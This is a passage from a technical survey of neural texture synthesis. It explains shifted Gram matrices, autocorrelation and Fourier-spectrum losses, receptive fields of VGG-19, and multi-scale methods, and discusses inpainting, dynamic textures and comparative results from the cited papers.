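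Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020), in *High resolution neural texture synthesis with long range constraints*, are less satisfied with the methods then available for long-range structure, including this one. They did not run it, so their experiments do not show how well it performs.

### A face and a filled hole

One test image was a photograph of Leonardo DiCaprio's face. The Gatys procedure scrambled the face, whereas the version using shifted copies kept the eyes aligned and similar, the hair above the forehead, and the chin below the mouth.

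An average over all positions can capture a spatial relation that occurs only once in the picture, such as the distance between two eyes. If a channel is active almost only at the eyes, its average product with a shifted copy of itself depends almost entirely on that distance.

The matrices also record direction. The earlier picture has sky in the top half and grass in the bottom half. For a vertical shift of one third of the height, a third of all positions have sky with grass that far below. If the grass is above the sky instead, no position does, although the ordinary Gram matrix is nearly the same.

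The face is a single example, and it also shows that preserving layout can conflict with producing a new image. A new sample of a brick wall can have straight rows and different bricks, but a face with every feature in the right place is close to a copy of the photograph.

Inpainting, which fills a missing part of an image, avoids this conflict because the result is supposed to fit the original. Berger and Memisevic used one patch covering the hole and its surroundings, and another as the example texture. They started the search from the first patch with the hole painted grey, and penalised changes to the pixels around the hole. They report that the filled areas looked much better than those made with the ordinary Gram loss.

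Shifting the feature maps suits inpainting because it pairs features inside the hole with known features outside it, which serve as a fixed reference.

Results were less clear in style transfer. When Berger and Memisevic repainted a landscape in the style of another season, their images resembled those from the original method, though they thought the colour of the sky and the look of the leaves and branches were somewhat better.

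A month earlier, Novak and Nikulin (2016), in *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, had tried a similar idea with very short shifts. They correlated each feature with features at the eight adjacent positions, diagonals included. This changed the results considerably, more often for the worse. One possible reason is that style transfer already takes its layout from the photograph being repainted, so constraints from the painting's layout can conflict with it. (The same paper recommends an "activation shift", but this means adding a constant to every activation and moves nothing in space.)

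### Mirrored feature maps

The second copy of the feature maps does not have to be a shifted one. To make symmetric images, Berger and Memisevic flipped it from left to right:

$$G^{lr}_{ij}=\sum_{r}\sum_{c=1}^{W}F_i(r,c)\,F_j(r,W+1-c).$$

They added this term, and a similar one for top-to-bottom flips, to the ordinary Gram loss. On abstract, symmetric example images, the Gatys procedure lost the symmetry. With the new terms, objects that were symmetric in the example were also symmetric in the synthesis.

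Capturing mirror symmetry requires products between different channels. A line that leans left in one half of a symmetric image leans right in the other, so the two halves activate different channels. The match appears in the off-diagonal entry for that pair of channels but may not appear in the diagonal entries.

Unlike a shift, a flip depends on absolute position, because the mirror line always runs through the middle of the image. If the ring is cut open into a row, layout Q is 11110000 and its mirror image is 00001111, so the average of AA is 0. Moving the pattern two places to the left, with wrapping, gives 11000011, which is its own mirror image, so the average becomes 0.5. Flipping therefore suits images with a central axis, but would not suit a texture of many symmetric objects scattered across the frame.

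### The number of statistics and the variety of results

The recommended shifts add 2,310,144 numbers to the roughly 177,000 in the ordinary Gram matrices. An image of 384 × 384 pixels has only 442,368 colour values, so the extra statistics alone outnumber the values they constrain by more than five to one. If the statistics were all independent and the search matched them exactly, it generally could not produce a new sample.

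Berger and Memisevic nevertheless report that the extra terms do not reduce the variety of the textures, even when the example is irregular. They argue that the loss still does not measure the global arrangement of objects. As evidence, they show two syntheses of each texture that started from different noise.

Redundancy and inexact matching probably explain why the results can still vary, as with the ordinary Gram matrices. DuTell and colleagues found a similar redundancy in their wavelet-based model, where matching a random 1,000 of its 28,929 statistics was sometimes enough to produce an acceptable texture.

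But two syntheses can look different even if both consist of pieces copied from the example and put in different places. Moving a large piece changes the shifted products mainly near its edges, so the loss penalizes this copying only slightly. Berger and Memisevic say their method does not simply copy the example, but they did not measure how similar the pieces were.

Later work gives some reason for caution. Brochard, Zhang and Mallat (2022), in *Generalized Rectifier Wavelet Covariance Models For Texture Synthesis*, used shifted products of the same form, but took their channels from wavelet responses, with negative values set to zero and the mean then subtracted. They compared three models:

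- The small model used shifts only between a channel and itself, and compared only neighbouring scales.
- The intermediate model used shifts between all the pairs of channels it compared, across all scales. The shifts made it about ten times larger.
- The large model had four times as many statistics again, because it compared more combinations of phases.

The intermediate model reproduced shapes and contours better than the small one, though the wider range of scales may explain part of the improvement. The large model tended to memorise patches of the example, and Brochard and colleagues chose the intermediate model for the rest of their work. They also found that, for non-stationary images, memorisation sometimes depended on which statistics they matched rather than how many.

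Gonthier and colleagues saw near-copies of the example with a different method, which begins by synthesising a small version of the texture. This happened when that version was so small that the ordinary Gram matrices had up to a hundred times as many entries as it had pixels. The researchers suggest that the large number of statistics may be the cause.

None of these experiments tested the 2016 method, which uses far fewer statistics per pixel than Gonthier and colleagues' worst case. The experiments do show that shifted products can improve shapes and that too many statistics can lead to copying. Whether the recommended shifts add enough statistics to cause copying probably depends on the texture, and two examples per texture are too few to tell.

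### What the shifted products leave open

Using every shift would require too many products. At pool1, a 384-pixel image has 192 × 192 positions, which allows 383 × 383 different shifts. For all pairs of the layer's 64 channels, this gives about 300 million distinct values. Nikulin and Novak (2016), in *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, called the full set computationally infeasible and kept only the correlations of each channel with itself.

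Berger and Memisevic instead chose a few horizontal and vertical shifts, so no term directly constrains a diagonal relation. These shifts can still record the stagger in a brick wall, because a vertical shift of one course pairs each upright joint with the middle of a brick. But in a texture of scattered dots, each with a partner 60 pixels to the right and 60 pixels down, the horizontal and vertical products would contain almost no trace of the pairing unless a single activation covered both dots. Brochard and colleagues reduced this problem by using shifts in the same directions as their wavelets, at distances that double from one shift to the next.

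Using every shift in every direction would still leave some layouts undetermined, because each product involves only two positions. The rings 11011000 and 11100100 have the same average of AA at every shift: 0.25 at shift 1, 0.125 at shift 2, and 0.25 at shifts 3 and 4. The averages of all the other products match too. But only the second ring has three A's in a row, and neither ring can be rotated or reflected into the other. Yellott's theorem guarantees that products of three positions would distinguish them. A channel whose filter covers three neighbours would also distinguish them.

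The shifted terms also don't constrain absolute position, apart from effects at the border. Of the 70 layouts with P's Gram matrix, only two also match P at shift 1: P itself and the same stripes moved by one place. This is useful for textures, since a new sample of a brick wall should be able to start in the middle of a brick. However, the shifted terms cannot replace regional statistics in experiments that need to keep each part of a scene in its place.

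### High-resolution inpainting and moving textures

*Image Inpainting for High-Resolution Textures using CNN Texture Synthesis* (Laube, Grunwald and colleagues, 2017) used Berger and Memisevic's loss as part of a system that filled 512 × 512 pixel holes in 2,048 × 2,048 texture images. The system used one shift per layer, of 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3 positions from conv1_1 to pool4, and gave the shifted loss ten times the weight of the ordinary Gram loss.

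The network worked on patches of 256 × 256 pixels, which are too small to show the entire hole, so Laube and colleagues used two branches. One processed the patch in full detail, and the other processed a reduced view of the hole and its surroundings, with the patch inserted in position. They first matched only the reduced view to establish the large pattern, then matched mainly the detail. At pool4, a shift of 3 positions covers 48 pixels of the network's input, but 192 pixels of the original image when the view is reduced to a quarter of its full width. Shrinking the image therefore accounts for much of the distance over which the system can compare features.

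Filling one hole took about eight minutes. Laube and colleagues compared the filled area with the original using structural dissimilarity, where lower is better. Their method scored 0.057 on a dotted cloth and 0.284 on bricks, slightly better than Photoshop's 0.064 and 0.302. It did worse on wood, scoring 0.081 to Photoshop's 0.057, although Photoshop visibly repeated knotholes from elsewhere in the image. The filled bricks sometimes changed colour slightly because neighbouring patches used different parts of the image as examples. Laube and colleagues did not test the system without the shifted terms, so these scores do not show how much the shifts contributed.

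*Dynamic Texture Synthesis by Incorporating Long-Range Spatial and Temporal Correlations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to moving textures such as flags and fountains. It built on an existing method that uses one network for the appearance of each frame and another for the motion between consecutive frames, and matches Gram matrices in both. For appearance, it added horizontal and vertical shifts of 8, 16, 32 and 128. For motion, it compared frames two and four apart as well as consecutive ones.

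The older method had trouble with structures that extend across the frame. With the changes, the boundary between two colours on a waving flag stayed sharp as it moved, and the solid parts of a fountain stayed still behind the water. The new method also removed sudden jumps in smaller structures, such as the edges of candles, and still worked on uniform textures. Generating eight frames of 256 × 256 pixels took 10 to 30 minutes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the resolution was low and complicated motion remained difficult. Since they changed both the appearance and the motion terms, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the spatial shifts.

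The unshifted matrix was still in use in 2026. De Paolis and colleagues used it to compare how different networks represent textures, and noted that the resulting images do not preserve spatial structure, which is not necessarily a defect for their purpose. DuTell and colleagues cite evidence that long-range relations improve moving textures, but their video model does not use shifted products. Its filters extend over several frames, so a single activation can respond to movement. On five test videos, the model matched the motion better than a competing method but the appearance less well.

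Adding shifts would also greatly enlarge a compact model like theirs. The version for still images has 240 channels, so one horizontal shift would add 57,600 numbers, about twice as many as the model now contains.

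## Matching autocorrelation or the Fourier spectrum

Berger and Memisevic multiplied every pair of channels, which limited them to a few shifts. One can instead use every shift but multiply each channel only with shifted copies of itself, which gives the channel's autocorrelation. In pool2, which has 128 channels, each shift then adds 128 numbers instead of 16,384.

### Deep correlations

Sendik and Cohen-Or (2017), in *Deep Correlations for Texture Synthesis*, used autocorrelations to capture the regularities of a texture. For channel $n$, on a map of $H$ rows and $W$ columns, they compute

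$$R_n(i,j)=\frac{1}{(H-|i|)(W-|j|)}\sum_{r,c}F_n(r,c)\,F_n(r+i,\,c+j),$$

where the sum covers the positions at which the map and its shifted copy overlap. The shifts $i$ and $j$ run up to half the height and half the width in each direction. Dividing by the number of overlapping positions matters because a long shift would otherwise give a low value simply for lack of overlap. The entries for long shifts are still less reliable. On a map of 64 × 64 positions, shifting by 32 both ways leaves only a quarter of the positions to average.

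The loss is a quarter of the summed squared differences between the new image and the example:

$$E=\tfrac14\sum_{n,i,j}\left(\hat R_n(i,j)-R_n(i,j)\right)^2 .$$

Sendik and Cohen-Or apply this term to pool2 only and keep the Gram loss on pool1 to pool4. They also add a smoothness term and a diversity term. Li Wang explains in the reading notes *Archive_papers* that the smoothness term penalises a pixel only if it differs from all its neighbours. A pixel on an edge still resembles the neighbours on its own side, so the term removes small checkered flaws without blurring edges.

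The diversity term rewards features that differ from those of the example. Copying is a concern because a layer can have more distinct autocorrelation values than the image has colour values. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels, which has 196,608 colour values, pool2 has 64 × 64 positions, which allows 65 × 65 shifts. Opposite shifts give the same value, so each of the 128 channels has 2,113 distinct entries, and the layer has 270,464.

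*Synthesizing Diverse, High-Quality Audio Textures* (2018) adapted the method to sound and found that this diversity term can become arbitrarily negative. The search can then lower the total loss by moving ever further from the example without improving the other terms. The audio version replaces the term with a bounded one that also accounts for shifted copies. Gram matrices averaged over time gave excellent results for many sounds but did not preserve rhythm, which is a kind of layout in time, so the audio version also needs the autocorrelation.

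For images, *Non-Stationary Texture Synthesis by Adversarial Expansion* (2018) reports that Sendik and Cohen-Or's method considerably improves results on regular textures but still cannot handle structure that changes across the image. The method has this limit because its formula averages over all positions, as the Gram matrix does.

Portilla and Simoncelli's earlier texture synthesis model already used autocorrelation, which accounts for 525 of its 710 numbers. Of these, 125 describe progressively blurred copies of the image, and 400 describe the strength of the wavelet responses. Each set covers shifts of only up to three positions, but on the coarsest copy that corresponds to 48 pixels in the original.

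Gatys and colleagues dropped these comparisons between positions when they adopted the Gram matrix. Sendik and Cohen-Or restored them, using learned features and much longer shifts.

### Which side a feature is on

Autocorrelation cannot capture where two different features lie relative to each other. For example, a cloth might have red stripes (A) and blue stripes (B) on a white background, drawn on the ring of eight positions with dots for white. Each colour has its own channel.

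| Layout | AA and BB at shifts 0 and 4 | AB at the same position | AB with B one step to the right of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B · · A B · · | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B A · · B A · · | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B both at positions 1 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

At all other shifts AA and BB are zero, so the three layouts have identical autocorrelations. Sliding all the blue stripes sideways does not change any product of blue with blue. The Gram matrix rules out the third layout, in which the stripes lie on top of each other, but it is the same for "A left of B" and "B left of A". The shifted product of the two channels differs between these two. Sendik and Cohen-Or's combined loss contains the Gram matrix and the autocorrelations but not this product, so it would be the same for the first two layouts.

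A proposition by Wang and colleagues states this in general terms, using the covariances $C_{ij}(s)$ between channels $i$ and $j$ at shift $s$. The Gram matrix contains these covariances only at zero shift. Autocorrelation contains them at every shift, but only between a channel and itself. The order of A and B appears only in the covariances between different channels at nonzero shifts, which neither statistic contains.

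In a real network, a single filter may cover both stripes and respond to their order. The gap therefore matters mostly for features further apart than the receptive fields, such as a lamp that always hangs to the left of a door. The missing products may matter at shorter distances too, since Brochard and colleagues got better contours with a model that included them. They also found that they could drop the shifts between different colour channels with little visible loss, which cut the size of their colour model by two thirds.

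### The Wiener–Khinchin theorem

Computing an autocorrelation directly is slow because it requires multiplying the values at every pair of positions. By the Wiener–Khinchin theorem, the autocorrelation is the inverse Fourier transform of the power spectrum, so a fast Fourier transform can compute it more quickly. Matching the full autocorrelation is therefore equivalent to matching the magnitudes of the Fourier spectrum.

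The Fourier transform rewrites a feature map as a sum of waves. For a single row of $M$ positions that wraps round at the ends, it is

$$\mathcal F f(\omega)=\sum_{k} f(k)\,e^{-2\pi i\omega k/M}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the number of cycles the wave completes along the row. Each value is a complex number whose length gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives its phase, which sets where the crests lie. The squared lengths form the power spectrum.

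Let $A(s)=\frac1M\sum_k f(k)f(k+s)$ be the autocorrelation. Taking its Fourier transform and writing $m$ for $k+s$ gives

$$\sum_s A(s)\,e^{-2\pi i\omega s/M}=\frac1M\Big(\sum_k f(k)\,e^{2\pi i\omega k/M}\Big)\Big(\sum_m f(m)\,e^{-2\pi i\omega m/M}\Big)=\frac1M\left|\mathcal F f(\omega)\right|^2 .$$

The two brackets are complex conjugates, so their phases cancel. The power spectrum is therefore the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation, apart from a constant factor, so each determines the other. Norbert Wiener proved a version of the theorem for fixed functions in 1930, and Aleksandr Khinchin published one for stationary random processes in 1934.

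Applied to channel A of the earlier ring layouts, the formula gives these values of $|\mathcal F f(\omega)|^2/8$:

| Cycles round the ring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 10101010 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Q: 11110000 | 2 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Apart from the constant part at zero cycles, the fine stripes have all their power in one wave with four cycles. The broad dark half of Q has most of its power in the wave with one cycle. The spectra of periodic textures generally have a few strong peaks like this.

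The Fourier transform also preserves sums of squared differences, up to a constant. If shifts wrap around and all carry equal weight, the squared-error losses on the autocorrelations and on the power spectra are therefore equal up to the same constant, even when they are not zero.

Wrapping introduces false neighbours. In an image of a wall five and a half bricks wide, for example, it joins the right edge to the left edge in the middle of a brick. Wang and colleagues found that wrapped shifts and Sendik and Cohen-Or's overlap weights gave comparable results on images of 256 × 256 pixels. Both reproduced long-range structure that the Gram matrix alone lost.

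### Replacing the Gram matrices

Gonthier and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2022, use the theorem directly. For channel $p$ of layer $l$, with $N_l$ positions, they match

$$A^l_p=\frac{1}{N_l^2}\left|\mathcal F(f^l_p)\right|^2 .$$

They describe this as similar to Sendik and Cohen-Or's constraint, but computed in the Fourier domain and without the overlap weights. The Fourier version covers all possible shifts at once.

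Using a Fourier transform takes far less arithmetic than computing the autocorrelation directly. For an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, a pool2 map has 65,536 positions, so the direct method needs about 4.3 billion products per channel, while a fast Fourier transform takes about a million steps. Gonthier and colleagues report that Sendik and Cohen-Or's code took roughly a day for an image of this size, while the Gatys procedure took half an hour. They attribute much of the delay to a gradient calculation that did not fit in the graphics card's memory.

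They also dropped the Gram matrices and the smoothness and diversity terms. In their comparison, this simpler loss did better than the full deep-correlation method, which improved large structures but left some out and added visible flaws. They suggest that the extra terms may have made the results worse, and conclude that the Gram matrices are unnecessary once the loss includes the full autocorrelation of the features.

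This is surprising after the example of the striped cloth, where the red and blue stripes can shift relative to each other without changing the autocorrelations. Channels in a real network are less free to shift independently because they all respond to the same pixels. Moving the blue stripes changes every channel whose filters cover both colours, and most filters in a trained network combine several colours and edges.

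The large number of statistics probably helps too. Over the five layers that Gonthier and colleagues use, the autocorrelations of a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image have about 49 million distinct entries, nearly 16 times the number of colour values in the image, while the Gram matrices have about 177,000. Matching autocorrelations instead of Gram matrices makes the loss simpler to state, but there are far more statistics to match.

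Gonthier and colleagues checked whether such a large description forces the synthesis to copy the example. They found the best-matching patch of the example for each pixel of a synthesis, then looked for areas where neighbouring pixels had matches in neighbouring places. Only the methods that paste patches showed large copied areas. Matching autocorrelation may avoid such copying partly because it leaves the phases free, at least within each channel taken separately.

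Autocorrelation can still determine some images with few statistics. Brochard and colleagues found black-and-white images that only the Portilla–Simoncelli model reproduced exactly, even though it used far fewer statistics than the other models. When they removed its shifted products, it sometimes failed to reproduce these images exactly.

The case for replacing the Gram matrices is also weaker than the best images suggest. When initialized from a smaller synthesized image, the autocorrelation loss sometimes gave clearly better results than any other method, especially on very structured textures. But it failed outright on one of the four textures that Gonthier and colleagues show in detail, and it could leave flaws on others. In an automatic comparison of wavelet statistics over 20 textures, it ranked behind their versions that kept the Gram matrices. They left it out of their user study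 partly because of these failures and because they had too few participants to test every method.

### Matching the spectrum of the pixels

Six years earlier, Liu and Gousseau, with Gui-Song Xia, had constrained the spectrum of the image itself and kept the Gram matrices for everything else. They expected this to work because earlier researchers had shown that the spectrum alone can reproduce fine-grained textures without distinct elements, and because nearly periodic images, such as brick walls, have strong spectral peaks that a synthesis could be made to share.

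Let $I$ be the example and $\hat I$ the new image. Among all images with the same spectrum as $I$, the one closest to $\hat I$ is

$$\tilde I=\mathcal F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\mathcal F(\hat I)\,\mathcal F(I)^*}{\left|\mathcal F(\hat I)\,\mathcal F(I)^*\right|}\;\mathcal F(I)\right),$$

where the star denotes the complex conjugate and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns waves back into an image. The fraction has length one, and its angle is the difference between the phases of the two images. Multiplying it by $\mathcal F(I)$ cancels the example's phase and leaves the example's strength. The projection therefore keeps the phase of every wave in the new image and replaces its strength. This is the smallest possible change, because the point on a circle closest to a given point lies in the same direction from the centre.

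The additional loss is half the squared distance to the projection, and its gradient is simple:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{spe}}=\tfrac12\|\hat I-\tilde I\|^2,\qquad \nabla\mathcal L_{\text{spe}}=\hat I-\tilde I,\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{Gram}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{spe}} .$$

Liu and Gousseau set $\beta$ to $10^5$ and the weight of each Gram layer to $10^9$. The two losses have different units, so the ratio of these weights doesn't measure the losses' relative importance. The Fourier transforms take almost no time compared with the network, so a synthesis still took about 15 minutes on an ordinary four-core processor.

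If the phases of each colour channel could change independently, red and blue stripes could shift relative to each other. In the version that Gonthier and colleagues later used, each wave's phase changes by the same amount in red, green and blue. This preserves the offsets between colours, so the constraint distinguishes a red stripe to the left of a blue one from the reverse.

The two kinds of spectrum loss also weight errors differently. Suppose one wave has a strength of 90 instead of 100, and another has 0 instead of 10. Liu and Gousseau's loss compares strengths, so the two errors count equally. A loss on power spectra compares squared strengths, which differ by 1,900 and 100. It then squares those differences, so the first error counts 361 times as much. A feature-autocorrelation loss therefore gives most weight to the strongest peaks, which may suit very regular textures better than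 subtle ones.

### Seams, bricks and complicated tiles

Matching the spectrum can correct faults that barely change the Gram loss. The ring 10100101 consists of two striped halves that are out of step. The wave with four cycles has a power of 2 in the striped layout P but 0 in this ring, because the contributions of the two halves cancel.

The main peaks in the spectrum also disappear on the earlier checkerboard of 32 × 32 squares if the seam runs down the middle. Moving the seam by one column restores a sixteenth of their original height, and moving it further restores more. The spectrum loss therefore falls as the seam approaches the edge, unlike the Gram loss. Each wave extends across the whole image, so it gives distant squares the common reference they otherwise lack.

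This agrees with Liu and Gousseau's results, in which the spectrum term restored order to a checkerboard and brick walls. The term worked less well on their zellige mosaics, and the result for their most difficult example was fairly orderly, but its small elements were wrong.

This is likely because the spectrum measures how much of each wave an image contains, but not how the waves combine into a shape. A checkerboard has a simple repeating unit that the Gram matrices can describe locally. In an intricate mosaic, the repeating unit may be larger than the receptive fields, in which case neither statistic describes the unit's interior.

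The best value of $\beta$ depends on the texture. Gonthier and colleagues tried five values from 0 to $10^8$ and found that about $10^5$ worked best for bricks, but values that high could damage irregular textures. This fits the slightly worse results for some irregular textures in Wallis and colleagues' observer test. Choosing $\beta$ automatically was still an open problem in 2022.

Gonthier and colleagues describe a variant by other researchers that computes the spectrum within windows, for images whose structure varies from place to place. Like averaging within regions, this ties the statistics to locations in the image. *A geometrically aware auto-encoder for multi-texture synthesis* (2023) still described periodic and long-range textures as a challenge. It listed the spectrum constraint alongside networks that take information about the period as an extra input.

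### Phases and edges

If the spectrum fixes the bricks, one might ask why the Gram matrices are needed at all. The reason is that edges depend on phase. A single bright dot on the ring, 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0, is a sum of waves of equal strength whose crests all meet at position 1. Reversing the one wave that alternates at every step leaves all the strengths unchanged but gives

0.75, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25.

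The dot is fainter and ripples now cover the ring. If all the phases are random, the dot vanishes into noise. An edge breaks up in the same way.

*VibrantLeaves* (2025), a generator of artificial training images, reflects this difference. It uses coloured noise, noise with a chosen power spectrum, for fine random grain. For repeating patterns, it starts from sine waves and clips them at a threshold, which produces sharp boundaries that random phases would not.

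The loss of phase also explains why the spectrum of a feature map contains information that the spectrum of the pixels lacks. Liu and Gousseau's constraint applies to the pixels, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a constraint on feature maps, and the two are not equivalent. A filter alone multiplies the strength of each wave by a fixed factor. If each channel were only a filtered copy of a greyscale image, the pixel spectrum would determine every channel's autocorrelation, and matching those autocorrelations would add nothing.

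The difference arises when the network replaces negative values with zero. In the altered dot, this leaves 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25, with a mean square of 0.102, compared with 0.125 for the original dot. After this step, the feature spectrum does depend on the phases of the pixels. This helps explain how Gonthier and colleagues could discard the Gram matrices while Liu and Gousseau could not.

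Okada and Motoyoshi (2021), in *Human Texture Vision as Multi-Order Spectral Analysis*, tested a similar idea without a trained network. They kept the spectrum of a greyscale image and added a second spectrum, computed from how strongly wave-like filters responded to the image. This second spectrum covers orientation and scale as well as the two spatial dimensions, so it also records how different filters respond together. Everything else was random, apart from a final step that matched the distribution of brightness.

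Eight observers ranked five syntheses of each of 300 natural textures by their similarity to the original. Images that kept only the pixel spectrum and the brightness distribution rarely ranked highly. Those that also kept a second spectrum, computed across both filters and positions, most often ranked second, behind the Portilla–Simoncelli model. A version that computed the second spectrum only across positions did significantly worse, so relations between filters mattered as well as relations between positions.

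The two spectra worked particularly well for strongly periodic textures such as tiles and bricks. They failed on complex shading, for instance on bumpy surfaces lit from one side. Portilla and Simoncelli's model uses 96 numbers to describe how phases at neighbouring scales relate, and without them its syntheses lost their shadows and looked much flatter. Those relations are probably part of what the two spectra leave out.

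## Larger receptive fields and several resolutions

Shifted products and spectra restore layout by comparing distant positions. An ordinary Gram matrix can also record a relation between two positions if a single activation depends on both. Researchers have therefore tried layers with larger receptive fields and shrunk the image so that the existing fields cover more of it.

### How far VGG-19 reaches

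Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for the width of the receptive field after $L$ layers:

$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i .$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter width in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. VGG-19's convolutional layers have a width of 3 and a stride of 1, and its pooling layers have a width and stride of 2. In the fourth block, neighbouring inputs are 8 pixels apart, so each of the four convolutional layers adds 16 pixels to the receptive field. Together they widen it from 52 pixels at pool3 to 116, and the pooling layer adds the last 8.

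| Layer | Pixels between positions | Receptive field in pixels | Share of a 1,024-pixel width |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| pool1 | 2 | 6 | 0.6% |
| pool2 | 4 | 16 | 1.6% |
| pool3 | 8 | 52 | 5% |
| pool4 | 16 | 124 | 12% |
| pool5 | 32 | 268 | 26% |

Berger and Memisevic give 264 pixels for pool5, a difference too small to matter here. The 16-layer version of the network has one fewer convolutional layer in each of the last three blocks. Its receptive fields are 100 pixels wide at pool4 and 212 at pool5, according to *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014).

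The pool4 receptive field spans almost half the width of a 256-pixel image but only an eighth of the width of a 1,024-pixel one. Gonthier and colleagues found that the Gatys procedure struggled with large structures in 1,024-pixel textures, which they attribute to the size of the receptive fields.

The part of the field that most affects the activation is narrower still, because pixels near the centre have more paths to it. With three layers of width 3 in one dimension, the central pixel has seven paths to the activation and the outermost pixel has one. If all of VGG-19's weights were equal, about 95% of the paths to a pool4 activation would start in the middle 62 pixels of its 124-pixel field. Trained weights are not equal, but Luo and colleagues describe a similar concentration around the centre.

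### Deeper layers and larger filters

Adding pool5 should more than double the receptive field of the statistics. Berger and Memisevic tried this on a 264 × 264 pixel image, a size chosen to match that field. The synthesized image was still mostly unstructured and had no spatial regularity, which agrees with the earlier finding that layers beyond pool4 did not improve the results.

Even at pool5, only activations near the centre depend on the whole of such an image. The receptive field of a corner activation is centred about 16 pixels from each of the two nearest edges, so most of the field lies outside the image, and the part inside covers about a third of the image.

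Liu, Gousseau and Xia suspected that VGG-19's filters were too small or its layers too few, but neither adding layers nor using VGG-m, a network with 7 × 7 filters, restored the large-scale regularity. The larger filters are a smaller change than they seem, because a 7 × 7 filter on the pixels covers the same area as three successive 3 × 3 layers.

A wide field helps only if some channel responds to the long-range arrangement. Suppose every position on the ring of eight had a channel that summed A over the whole ring. Its value would be 4 everywhere in both the striped layout P and the half-and-half layout Q, so its Gram matrix would be the same for both. A channel with the same field that alternately added and subtracted A around the ring would reach 4 in P and stay at 0 in Q, so its Gram matrix would distinguish the two layouts.

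Object recognition does not obviously require such a channel. Berger and Memisevic's argument about displaced copies implies that even a network that learned some long-range relations would have too few channels for all of them.

Later networks have much larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues calculate field widths of 483 pixels for the final layers of ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 2,071 for Inception-v4. Classification accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the field's width, but these networks also differ in depth, number of filters and training methods. Araujo and colleagues conjecture that a large field is necessary for good recognition, but say it is not sufficient.

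De Paolis and colleagues tested Gram matrices from twelve networks, including ResNets with up to 152 layers. They used the matrices to sort 5,640 texture photographs into 47 clusters, then compared the clusters with 47 classes based on human descriptions such as "striped" and "scaly". Perfect agreement would give about 5.5 bits of information about a photograph's class. The actual amount generally rose with depth, but reached only about 2.7 bits at the best layer.

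Deeper features therefore help, but half the information is still missing. The test does not isolate the effect of layout, because a cluster can differ from a human class for many other reasons, such as colour.

### Matching several sizes at once

Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width makes a 124-pixel receptive field span 496 of the original pixels. It also removes fine detail, so an artist using the Gatys procedure had to choose which scale of a texture to capture. *High-Resolution Multi-Scale Neural Texture Synthesis* (Snelgrove, 2017) avoids this choice by matching Gram matrices at several image sizes at once.

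His method uses a Gaussian pyramid, a stack of copies in which each level is a blurred and shrunken version of the one before. The network processes every level of the example and of the new image. If $G^{l,s}$ is the Gram matrix of layer $l$ at pyramid level $s$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_s\sum_l\left\|\hat G^{l,s}-G^{l,s}\right\|^2 .$$

A single-level pyramid is equivalent to the Gatys procedure. Snelgrove generally used five levels, so an image 1,024 pixels wide also appears at widths of 512, 256, 128 and 64.

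He matched only pool1 and conv3_2. The receptive field of conv3_2 is 32 pixels wide, which corresponds to 512 pixels of the original image at the smallest level of the pyramid. The two layers have about 35,000 distinct Gram entries per level, or 175,000 over all five levels. The reduced Gatys description has almost the same total, but its largest receptive field is 124 pixels wide, about a quarter of the pyramid's.

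Snelgrove prefers the pyramid to deeper layers because deeper features become more abstract as they cover more of the image. In a pyramid, the same channel can detect a corner in a flake of paint at one level and a corner in a large painted area at another. Adding pool1 also sometimes let the search escape a local optimum that would have trapped it with conv3_2 alone.

The coarse levels may also help the search because each pixel at the smallest level is an average over a block of at least 16 × 16 original pixels. Correcting that pixel shifts values across the whole block in the same direction, whereas corrections at full size can shift neighbouring areas in different directions.

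One example was a photograph of a rusty van with large patches of blue paint and red rust. The rust was rough and the paint smooth, with rounded chips in the paint along the boundary. Snelgrove's synthesis reproduced the patches as well as the surfaces and chips. The Gatys procedure kept some fine detail but almost completely lost the alternation of red and blue.

Snelgrove judged the results by eye. On his project page, he says the pyramid consistently does better when the example has a high resolution or interesting features at several scales. The pyramid does not compare positions with one another, and he suggests combining it with methods that do, such as shifted products.

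### Starting from a smaller synthesis

Another approach is to process the sizes one after the other. *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) had already worked from coarse to fine to speed up high-resolution style transfer. Gonthier and colleagues use the idea to preserve large structures in textures:

1. Shrink the example repeatedly by half, $K$ times in all.
2. Synthesise a texture from white noise to match the smallest example.
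3. Enlarge the result to twice its width by interpolating between pixels.
4. Use it as the starting image for a synthesis that matches the next larger example, and repeat until the texture has its full size.

The last synthesis uses the same loss as the Gatys procedure. No term in that loss enforces the coarse layout, but the search starts from that layout and the Gram loss does little to change it. Walls therefore tend to stay as straight or crooked as they were at the start.

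A better result from the same loss and a different starting image shows that the starting image matters a great deal. To tell whether the search from noise missed a lower loss or found an equally low one with the wrong layout, one would also need to compare the final losses.

The Gram matrices used for the small syntheses still average over all positions, so the rows of a brick wall can drift in the first small image, and the later stages will then preserve the drift. For regular textures, Gonthier and colleagues therefore also tested a version that constrains the power spectrum at every size.

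### What viewers preferred

Gonthier and colleagues compared five methods on 20 textures of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, which they divided into regular and irregular ones. The methods were the Gatys procedure, Snelgrove's pyramid, Sendik and Cohen-Or's deep correlations, and the coarse-to-fine method with and without the spectrum constraint.

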